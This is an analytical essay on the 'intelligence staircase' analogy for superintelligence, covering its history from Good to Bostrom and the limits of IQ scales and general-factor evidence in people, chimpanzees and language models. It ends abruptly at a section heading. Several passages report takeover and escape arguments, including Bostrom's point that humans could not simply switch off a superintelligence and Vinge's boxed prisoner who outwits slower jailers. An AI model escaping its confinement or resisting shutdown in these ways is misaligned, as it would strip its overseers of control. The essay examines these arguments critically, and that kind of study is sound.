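# The intelligence staircase: what the gap between humans and chimpanzees can and cannot tell us about superintelligence

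## The staircase picture and the argument built on it

The intelligence staircase is a picture that ranks all minds on one ascending scale. Ants are near the bottom, chimpanzees are higher, humans are above chimpanzees, and the steps above humans are for machines that might exist one day. Writers on artificial intelligence use the picture to reason about superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms humans at almost every kind of thinking. They argue by analogy that a superintelligent machine would be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, so humans could neither understand it nor decide their own fate once it existed.

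The staircase comes from Tim Urban's two-part introduction to AI, published on the blog Wait But Why in 2015. In his example, a chimpanzee can get used to humans and skyscrapers, but it will never understand that humans built the skyscrapers. It sees anything that huge as part of nature, so besides being unable to build a tower, it cannot grasp that anyone could. Urban attributes this to "a small difference in intelligence quality", which he considers small because the staircase continues so far above us.

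Urban then places a slightly superintelligent machine two steps above humans. Its lead over us is as large as our lead over chimpanzees, and we could not comprehend what it does even if it tried to explain. A machine on the second-highest step of the drawing would be to us as we are to ants. Urban expects real superintelligence to go beyond that step too, because a smarter machine could improve its own intelligence faster. It might need years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's level, but only hours per step once it was two steps above us, and by ten steps above us it might climb four steps every second. Urban concludes that "there is no way to know what ASI will do", where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

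Urban says a chimpanzee could not catch up by thinking faster. Even with a brain sped up thousands of times and a decade to work, he argues, it could not figure out how to assemble an intricate model with a set of custom tools, which a human could do in a few hours. In his account, human brains have modules for complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning that chimpanzee brains lack, and extra time does not make up for their absence.

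### Where the picture came from

Most of this argument is older than the staircase. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine only with the cleverest human and doesn't involve animals or steps. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote the sentence without that condition. Good was in favor of building one, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with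 the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a faster humanlike mind. To show the difference, Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever produce any human insight. Urban's sped-up chimpanzee is the same thought experiment with a cleverer animal.

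The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a playful answer to the dog question in *Genius dogs*, a 1997 mailing-list post. He proposed training twenty poodles to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can in principle run any program. He would then upload their brains to an enormous computer and have them run a program for general intelligence, taking the majority's output so that an error by one bored dog would not spoil the result. Together the poodles would perform feats of genius, though none would understand what it was doing. Whether this answers Vinge depends on whether we credit the genius to the dogs or to the program.

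Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, drew the picture as a horizontal line in the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. Mouse, chimpanzee, "village idiot" and Einstein sit close together near the left end, the last two almost touching, and the line extends far to the right. The distances stand for differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and a chimpanzee differs from both by much more than they differ from each other. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky filled the empty end with planet-sized computers and galactic overminds from science fiction, and conceded that reasoning from fictional evidence is a fallacy.

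In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) uses distances in intelligence to define superintelligence. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers acknowledges that these definitions assume intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Under them, a machine that only gets faster does not get more intelligent.

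### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The fullest treatment is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit Bostrom with the term's formal definition. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes.

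A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. It does best on work that can be split into parallel parts, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. Companies and academic fields are modest examples of the same principle. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but better in kind, so it can do intellectual tasks that humans, in practice, cannot. Bostrom explains this form by pointing to the difference between humans and other animals, and between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it.

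The staircase depends on the quality of the machine's thinking. Humans would be in the position of the chimpanzee in front of the skyscraper only if the machine had ideas that humans could not reach in any amount of time. A speed superintelligence has thoughts that a human could also have, and a person with its notes and enough years could presumably follow them. Much the same is true of a collective made of humanlike members, although no one person might ever hold the whole result in mind.

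Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is good at from the start, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could in time build the others. A machine that begins as only a very fast human mind might therefore end up designing a mind of higher quality.

### Six premises

Chalmers gives three premises for a related argument, that AI++ will arrive. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, uses at least seven steps to reconstruct the book's case and the practical conclusions people draw from it. The staircase argument can be divided into six steps.

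1. Order: of any two minds, whether animal, human or artificial, either one is more intelligent than the other or they are equally intelligent.
2. Distance: the gap in intelligence between one pair of minds is larger than, smaller than or equal to the gap between any other pair.
3. Cause: humans are ahead of chimpanzees because individual human brains are better at thinking than individual chimpanzee brains.
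4. Room: levels of intelligence far above that of the most intelligent human are physically possible.
5. Repetition: a mind far enough above humans would differ from them as they differ from chimpanzees, and would have thoughts that they could never grasp.
6. Power: a large enough lead in thinking ability, whether in quality, speed or numbers, enables its holder to bring about chosen outcomes in the world even when others resist.

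Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the assumption that intelligences can be put in order, which they call the linear model of intelligence. They find it in Bostrom's account of a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, and later passes the combined intellect of all humanity. They also point out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence presupposes it, since a curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis. A ranking doesn't give distances, just as the finishing places in a race don't show how many seconds separated the runners. Urban's "two steps above us" is a claim about distance, so it requires more than a ranking.

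The clearest source for Cause is Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, which compares Kanzi, a bonobo who mastered 200 word-symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Bostrom says their brains are "basically the same thing", though one is a little larger and perhaps wired with a few extra tricks. Bostrom argues that only 250,000 generations separate both from their last common ancestor, too few for complicated new machinery to evolve, so relatively minor changes in the brain led from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles. Bostrom grants that accumulated technology is the immediate reason for modern wealth, but treats the human mind as the ultimate one. In a short 2009 essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also credits our brains with both our social organization and our store of scientific knowledge. The 2014 book of the same name adds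 the case of isolated hunter-gatherer bands, whose skills Bostrom takes as evidence that better brains, and not just membership in a huge collective, account for much of what humans achieve.

The talk supports Room with physical differences in speed and size. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals in nerves travel at 100 meters per second at most, while signals in computers can travel at the speed of light. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse. The 2009 essay is more tentative about better architectures and learning algorithms, the advantages that bear on quality, which it describes as harder to predict but possibly even more important. Bostrom also expects a lot of room above human intelligence because humans were the first species to start a technological civilization. According to a line on organism.earth's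 page of Bostrom quotations, this means we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species" able to do it.

The repeated steps are Urban's own addition, though Vinge had already written that greater-than-human minds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Bostrom's talk makes a weaker claim, that any further significant change to the machinery of thought could have enormous consequences, which does not imply that we would be unable to understand them.

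Bostrom also uses the comparison with apes to discuss power. Pound for pound, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do (the book makes the same comparison with gorillas). Bostrom answers the suggestion that we could simply switch off a dangerous machine by asking why chimpanzees have not switched off humanity. His explanation is that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be better at that than we are.

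The argument has more than one conclusion, and the conclusions need different premises. The claim that humans could not understand a superintelligence needs Repetition and also Room, since without Room no such mind could exist. It does not need Order. A machine might have thoughts that we cannot grasp while lacking some that we have, so we could fail to understand it even if neither mind ranked above the other. Distance matters only for claims about how far up the change would come, such as Urban's. Cause serves as evidence. If chimpanzees cannot grasp skyscrapers because their brains lack some part that ours have, then one more part might put a machine equally far beyond us. If the human lead has another source, the comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence of what a better brain would bring.

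The claim that a machine could defeat us rests on Power and may not require a step up the staircase at all. Vinge's case against locking such machines up illustrates this. He describes a prisoner confined at home, with a thin data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find a way out, using only ideas that the jailers could have understood. Vinge calls this weak superhumanity. A large population of fast machines with ordinary human talents would fit Power equally well. Power concerns what a machine could do to people who resist, not whether it would have a motive to do it. Bostrom argues separately that high intelligence does not guarantee goals that humans would find worthwhile.

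Bostrom's forecast about the pace of progress depends on Distance. In his talk, he predicts many years of hard work to reach a mouse's level, many more to reach a chimpanzee's and then a village idiot's, and only moments after that to pass Witten. The last stretch goes quickly only if the village idiot and Witten are close together. Good's explosion requires Room, plus machines that keep getting better at designing machines. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires neither Order nor Distance, because a machine meets it by far outperforming people in one domain after another, whether or not anyone can combine the domains into a single score.

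### The picture in 2026

Writers still regularly use the comparison with animals, often without the staircase. In February 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, described being bitten by a pet rabbit. A pet tiger would have killed Smith, which is why people mostly keep animals smaller and weaker than themselves. Smith argues that nobody has had to apply that rule to intelligence before, because humans have been the most intelligent thing on the planet for all of recorded history. Smith thinks this will stop being true within a couple of years, and arguably already has, so that from now on we will all be "sleeping next to a tiger". As evidence, Smith cites AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its solutions to open mathematical problems.

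Smith concedes that there is no single unarguable measure of intelligence and that AI does not think as humans do, but replies that a submarine outruns fish without paddling fins. This argument assumes less than Urban's. It relies almost entirely on Power, drops the strict Order, and does not use Distance or Repetition, since a tiger can be dangerous without being incomprehensible.

Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter Notes from the Circus, attacked this kind of comparison in September 2026. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* criticizes podcast guests who ask listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has established what intelligence means. Brock wants the host to ask which properties of the animal we are attributing to the software, and how anyone established them. Brock objects to treating a system that is better at a task as generally smarter, and then as able to pursue a future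 of its own choosing. By the time the talk reaches extinction, Brock writes, "several separate claims have been compressed into a comparative adjective".

Brock and Smith agree that no accepted scale exists but disagree about what follows. Smith holds that "intelligence is as intelligence does" and that a long enough list of achievements settles the matter. Brock answers that success at familiar tasks need not show how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar ones, and that neither kind of success shows whether it has interests of its own. He accepts that software with access to consequential systems can cause destruction, but he asks anyone who brings up the gorilla to explain what the machine can accomplish and how those accomplishments would give it power over people who may oppose it.

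## What an IQ score measures and why it cannot be extended upward

According to the premise of Distance, we can compare the gap between a chimpanzee and a human with the gap between a human and a machine. People who want to put numbers on these gaps usually use IQ, probably because it is the only intelligence scale most people know. Whether IQ can support the premise depends on what kind of scale it is.

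### Ranks, intervals and ratios

The usual way of sorting scales came out of a long argument about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report in 1940, mainly about what "measurement" means. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had used as its test case, tried to settle the matter in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He counted any consistent rule for assigning numbers to things as measurement of some sort, and sorted scales by how freely we can change the numbers without losing information.

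A nominal scale only names things, as shirt numbers do for football players. An ordinal scale ranks them. Stevens's "classic example" is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and each mineral scratches the ones below it. Any other rising series of numbers would record the same order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in what is being measured. We can multiply all the numbers by a constant and add another constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit, but we cannot stretch one part of the scale more than another. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as long as another.

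The steps on an ordinal scale can differ a lot in size. Topaz, corundum and diamond are 8, 9 and 10 on the Mohs scale of hardness. Corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, as Brock points out in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), a second essay on Notes from the Circus. Mineralogists know this only because they have ways of measuring hardness other than the scratch test used for the Mohs scale.

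Suppose a test gives three minds scores of 10, 100 and 200. The gaps are 90 and 100, so the upper gap looks slightly larger. If we replace each score with its logarithm, the scores become 1, 2 and 2.3, with gaps of 1 and 0.3, so the lower gap is now more than three times the upper one. Both sets of numbers put the three minds in the same order. If the test establishes only that order, neither set is more correct, and the question of which gap is larger has no answer. This cannot happen on an interval scale. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and the second gap is twice the first on both scales. Distance therefore needs at least an interval scale.

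Stevens placed intelligence tests among the "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". He didn't want to forbid psychologists from averaging such scores, because averaging often led to useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. He was still unsure in 1959, when his table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, listed raw test scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include modern IQ scores, as interval with a question mark. Some statisticians dislike the whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use as a guide for designing statistical software. That dispute is about how to analyze data and doesn't affect the arithmetic of the three minds.

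### From mental age to a place in the crowd

The first IQs were quotients. A psychologist divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who did as well as the average ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. Mental age is counted in years of childhood development, and a year's progress at four need not equal a year's progress at fourteen, so the quotient can't be read as an amount of intelligence. The formula also doesn't work for adults. A 40-year-old would get an IQ of 150 by performing like the average 60-year-old, which wouldn't show exceptional ability.

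Modern tests use deviation IQ instead:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between a person's result and the average of a reference group. Test makers give the test to a sample of the population, rank the results, and fit them to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores 115 did better than about 84 percent of the group. The test makers impose the bell shape and the equal spacing of IQ points, so we can't infer from that spacing whether the underlying ability comes in equal steps. Brock adds that the scale has no zero, so a score of 140 does not represent twice the intelligence of a score of 70.

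Each score on the curve corresponds to a rarity:

| IQ | z | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

If the curve held all the way up, we would expect the highest scorer among the world's little over 8 billion people to have an IQ of about 195. It would take roughly nine Earths to find one person at 200, so no reference group could establish what that score means. In practice the problem starts at much lower scores. The best scorer in a sample of 2,000 people should land near 150, so anything higher relies on the assumed shape of the curve. Scores above 200 were easier to get under the old formula, which gave an IQ of 220 to a five-year-old who performed like an average eleven-year-old. That score has little in common with a deviation IQ of 220.

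### A machine with an IQ of 6,455

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines we learn that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do. We wouldn't even know whether it had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, since it might be a set of special-purpose programs that are superb at test questions and useless at most other things.

An IQ of 6,455 would also be meaningless even for a human. It is about 424 standard deviations above the human average. On the bell curve, the odds of a person scoring that high are one in a number with almost 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits. Counting correct answers instead of measuring rarity doesn't help either. If a test has 35 puzzles and one standard deviation is five puzzles, an IQ of 6,455 would mean solving over 2,100 more puzzles than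 the average person.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, made a similar complaint in March 2026, in posts that Smith quotes on Noahpinion. Chollet cited the prediction that "Future AI will have 10,000 IQ" as an example of people treating intelligence as an "unbounded scalar stat, like height". Height is a good contrast. Nobody is 10,000 centimeters tall, but we know exactly what it would mean, because a centimeter is the same length at any height. An IQ point has no meaning apart from the spread of scores in a group of people. (Chollet also thinks that intelligence has an upper limit, which is a separate claim.)

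### Testing a gorilla

Writers sometimes credit Koko, a gorilla whom the psychologist Francine Patterson taught to sign, with an IQ of about 80. Patterson used tests for young children, and in 1978 she described how poorly they suited a gorilla. One question asked where to shelter from the rain and offered a hat, a spoon, a tree and a house. Koko chose the tree, which Patterson had to mark wrong under the scoring rules. Marking that answer wrong made Koko's score too low, if anything, but the larger problem is that the score's meaning would be unclear even if every question had been fair to gorillas.

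A child's IQ compares the child with others of the same age. Under the old formula, a five-year-old with an IQ of 80 performs like an average four-year-old. Most such children grow into adults who can talk, work and run a household, but the score does not show whether a gorilla would develop in the same way. The reference group also changes over time. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, and test makers kept resetting the average to 100. By the later standard, an average person from almost 70 years earlier would score about 80. If IQ measured an absolute amount of intelligence, Koko would have been as intelligent as an average person from two or three generations earlier.

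### IQ tests for language models

TrackingAI, a website that compares AI models, uses a public Mensa Norway test of 35 visual pattern puzzles. The Croatian magazine Bug, in *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), explains the procedure. Models that can read images get the original puzzles, and the others get verbal descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask up to ten times, and it scores the latest answer.

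In the April 2026 results, which the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim printed in *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image-reading version of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Pro tied for first place at 145. The text version of GPT 5.4 Pro came last of the 26 entries, at 73. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus, by contrast, did better with text, scoring 130 from words and 82 from images. GPT 5.4 Pro's two scores differ by almost five standard deviations. On the human curve, a score of 145 falls in the top 0.2 percent of people and 73 in the bottom 4 percent.

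Another problem is that models may have been trained on the test questions. The Mensa Norway puzzles are online, so TrackingAI also keeps a second set of questions private. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. We would expect such a drop if some answers had leaked, although the private questions may be harder. Leaks cannot explain every discrepancy. The Bulgarian site Money.bg, in *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026), reported that an OpenAI Pro model scored 130 on the private test and 73 on the public one.

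Leaks don't explain the general rise in scores either. The models have become much better at this kind of puzzle. By July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 had reached 136 on the private test, 20 points above o3's result 15 months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable was next at 130. The Taiwanese outlet ETtoday reported these scores in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), and cautioned that they don't cover factual accuracy, the use of tools or long-term planning.

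A high score on pattern puzzles is informative about a person's wider abilities because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor, or g. This link holds for humans, and researchers would have to establish it separately for machines. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists several ways a language model might arrive at a correct answer, including sound reasoning, memorized patterns and lucky association. An accuracy score does not distinguish between them, even though how the model reached its answer affects how likely it is to get a slightly different question right.

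Google DeepMind tested something close to this in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, which asked 18 models simple everyday questions repeatedly and in several variants. The best models solved nearly every type of question at least once, but no model was right on every attempt, the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026). This suggests that success at hard puzzles is a poor guide to how reliably a model handles easy ones. It doesn't put the models below humans, because people also make mistakes on easy questions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect uneven ability even within a single domain, where a system may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

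### Has anyone shown that intelligence is a quantity?

Intelligence could still be a quantity that IQ measures poorly. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Joel Michell (1997) argued that psychologists had never checked whether the attributes they claim to measure are quantities. For Michell, an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be added as well as ordered, so that a larger amount consists of a smaller one plus a definite difference. Length meets this condition, as laying rods end to end shows. Mental abilities might not, and whether they do is an empirical question.

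Michell therefore gives any science of measurement two tasks. The scientific task, which should come first, is to find out whether the attribute is a quantity. The instrumental task is to build something that measures it. He accuses psychologists of going straight to the instrumental task. He blames Stevens's definition in particular, because if any rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement, nobody has a reason to ask whether the attribute is a quantity. Of 44 psychology books he found in one university library, 39 defined measurement in more or less Stevens's way. Michell called this situation a "methodological thought disorder".

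Michell accepts indirect evidence that an attribute is a quantity, which is the only kind physicists have for temperature and density. He thought psychologists could get such evidence from the theory of conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. The theory shows how the order of results can reveal whether two factors, such as a person's ability and a puzzle's easiness, add together to produce them.

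Its best-known test is double cancellation. Suppose that Ben does at least as well on puzzle 1 as Ann does on puzzle 2, and that Cat does at least as well on puzzle 2 as Ben does on puzzle 3. If performance depends on ability plus easiness, then:

Ben + puzzle 1 ≥ Ann + puzzle 2

Cat + puzzle 2 ≥ Ben + puzzle 3

If we add the two lines, Ben and puzzle 2 appear on both sides and cancel, so Cat must do at least as well on puzzle 1 as Ann does on puzzle 3. If the data clearly contradict this, no additive scale fits them. The test is informative only when simple ranking doesn't already guarantee the result, as it does when Cat is abler than Ann and puzzle 1 is easier than puzzle 3.

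Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, conceded that the charge fits classical test theory, the older approach behind much everyday testing. In that theory a person's true score is the average over an infinite series of imaginary retests, a definition that no data could contradict. They denied that it fits item response theory, which makes predictions about how people will answer particular questions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on ability minus difficulty:

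P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit higher and 88 percent when it is two units higher. Each additional unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, for any person and any question. If the model is true, ability has an interval scale, so we can compare gaps. Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe the model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. They admit that researchers can test the assumption that ability is a quantity only together with other assumptions, but they say this is true of hypotheses throughout science. They also point out that researchers regularly reject these models when the data do not fit.

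Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that when a model fails, psychologists blame everything except the assumption that the ability is a quantity. He looked through the field's textbooks and found none that raised the possibility that it isn't. A good fit doesn't prove that the ability is a quantity either, because test makers discard questions that spoil the fit, and the Rasch model can fit answers to questions about developmental stages that have an order but no amounts.

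Michell's most interesting objection concerns random error. If a person never made a careless mistake or a lucky guess, each answer would show only whether their ability reached the difficulty of the question, which gives an order but no distances. The Rasch model gets its distances from the gradual increase in the chance of success as ability rises, and this depends on the shape the model assumes for random error. Michell complains that psychologists therefore base the distances, which they want most, on error, which they know least about.

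The defenders later made a partial concession. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) grants that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint measurement, and maintains only that it could in principle. Conjoint measurement, the test Michell favors, has critics too. An abstract reproduced in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* calls it "practically useless".

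Optimists often appeal to the history of the thermometer. Early instruments could show only that one thing was warmer than another, and it took centuries to develop ones that measure temperature on an interval scale. Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* concludes that Michell has not ruled out similar progress in psychology, but that optimists now have to achieve it. This seems right to me about human testing, and it leaves Distance unproven rather than refuted.

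Extending the scale to cover apes and machines would be harder still. A machine that answers every question correctly has no finite score on a Rasch scale, because a higher ability estimate always fits a perfect record slightly better. Testers would need questions that the machine sometimes fails, but if no human can solve any of them, those questions can't measure the gap between the machine and humans. Intermediate test-takers could connect the two, much as chess ratings connect beginners to the best engines through the players in between. But this works only if every comparison along the way tests the same ability, and nobody has built such a series from chimpanzees through humans to machines.

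### The same problem in AI forecasts

Brock applies Michell's charge to people who forecast AI progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", and extrapolated to human-level AI by 2027. Brock objects that both assume a single scale with equal steps. School grades follow the order in which children develop, but that does not make them distances along one dimension.

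How fast progress looks depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In Altman's formula, intelligence is the logarithm of resources, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, and progress looks steady. If intelligence were the square root of resources, each tenfold increase would add about three times as much as the one before, and progress would look explosive. Both formulas rank every model in the same order. Altman could defend the logarithm by showing that it predicts scores on some benchmark, but someone would still have to show that equal steps in those scores are equal steps in intelligence.

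## Evidence for a general factor in people, apes and AI models

The premise of Order requires only that we can rank any two minds, not that we can measure the gap between them. The best evidence for it is that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and researchers have reported similar patterns in chimpanzees, mice and language models. If people who were good at arithmetic were no better than anyone else at other kinds of thinking, it would be hard to say what "more intelligent" meant.

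### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed the general factor, g, to explain it. Some invented numbers show the idea. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and the scores correlate like this (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one):

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
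| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, and a single factor could produce every one of them. Suppose the tests' correlations with the factor, called their "loadings", are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings. For vocabulary and arithmetic that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The products for the other five pairs also match their correlations, although real data never fit this exactly.

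Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81, 64, 49 and 36 percent, an average of 57.5 percent. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which would give 67 percent for the same table. It would still give 25 percent for four unrelated tests, because each test supplies a quarter of the total variation. Percentages from studies with different methods or numbers of tests are therefore only roughly comparable.

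In humans, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation, according to the summary in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Scores on g also predict educational attainment and job performance. Most importantly for Order, g factors extracted from independently designed test batteries correlate above 0.95, so how people rank hardly depends on which broad set of tests we use.

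### Other ways to get the same correlations

A factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another. If everyone in a group had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, however intelligent they were. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric* likewise argues that g is a feature of the population sample and does not measure how general any individual's abilities are.

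In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that g could arise from overlap between tests, without a single mechanism in the brain behind it. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, independent elements, which work better in some people than in others, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If the vocabulary test uses 81 percent of the elements, arithmetic 64 percent, puzzles 49 percent and memory 36 percent, we should expect exactly the correlations in the table above. The correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares, so for vocabulary and arithmetic it is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. We can't determine from the table alone whether Spearman or Thomson is right.

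Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities might start out unrelated but strengthen each other as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from a mathematics lesson, and practice at mathematical reasoning helps with difficult texts. After years of this, children who are good at reading tend to be good at mathematics too, even though the two abilities had no common cause at the start.

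Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it. Thomson and van der Maas accept the pattern but deny that it requires such a capacity. We can rank people by their overall scores either way. But if g comes from the way human tests overlap, or from the way human children develop, we have little reason to expect the same scale to apply to a very different mind.

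### General factors in chimpanzees

Much of the evidence on apes comes from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of short tasks about the physical and social world, such as keeping track of hidden food or following a person's gaze. In *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) Intelligence is Heritable*, Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer (2014) gave 13 of these tasks to 99 chimpanzees. The first component explained 23.6 percent of the variation in scores, well above the 7.7 percent we would expect from 13 unrelated tasks but well below the usual human figure. Genetic differences accounted for about 54 percent of the differences between chimpanzees on this component (a heritability of 0.54).

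The Conversation's *Chimpanzee intelligence has a genetic basis* reported that about half of the variation in chimpanzee intelligence is inherited. Language Log's *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* pointed out that this half refers to a component that accounts for only a quarter of the variation in test results, so the inherited share is about 13 percent of the total.

Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019), in *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence*, reanalyzed results from 86 of Hopkins's chimpanzees, which had taken the tests twice, on average 2.4 years apart. In the first round, a model with only a general factor fit badly, while models that added narrower abilities fit well. In the second round, the general factor still showed up clearly, but the two reasoning abilities did not. The chimpanzees' positions on the general factor correlated 0.75 between rounds. The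 models also did not hold for 106 chimpanzees tested by another laboratory. Measurement noise may explain some of these inconsistencies. On the typical task, the chimpanzees' scores in the two rounds correlated only 0.24, and such noisy measurements can hide a relationship between abilities.

Those 106 chimpanzees came from a study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010), which compared them with 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks. Both species had a factor for spatial thinking. The chimpanzees had one other factor, which covered physical and social tasks together, while the children had a separate factor for each. This difference is hard to interpret because most of the tasks were only weakly related to the chimpanzees' factors.

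A later study, *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, found a larger difference. In it, 185 preschoolers and 55 chimpanzees did nine tasks that tested mental skills such as self-control. Most of the correlations between task scores were positive in the children but not in the chimpanzees, although chance could have distorted the pattern in a sample of only 55.

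Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that the results from rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor reflected general intelligence, especially in primates. Animal studies typically find a factor that explains 30 to 60 percent of the variation in performance, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds. But many tasks for animals involve learning which cue leads to food, so an animal that learns such associations quickly could do well on all of them without being good at anything else.

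Two replies to the review criticized inferring a capacity from correlations. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, also raised concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, called general intelligence a statistical abstraction and argued that it explains nothing about how the underlying mental processes work or evolved.

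### Differences between species

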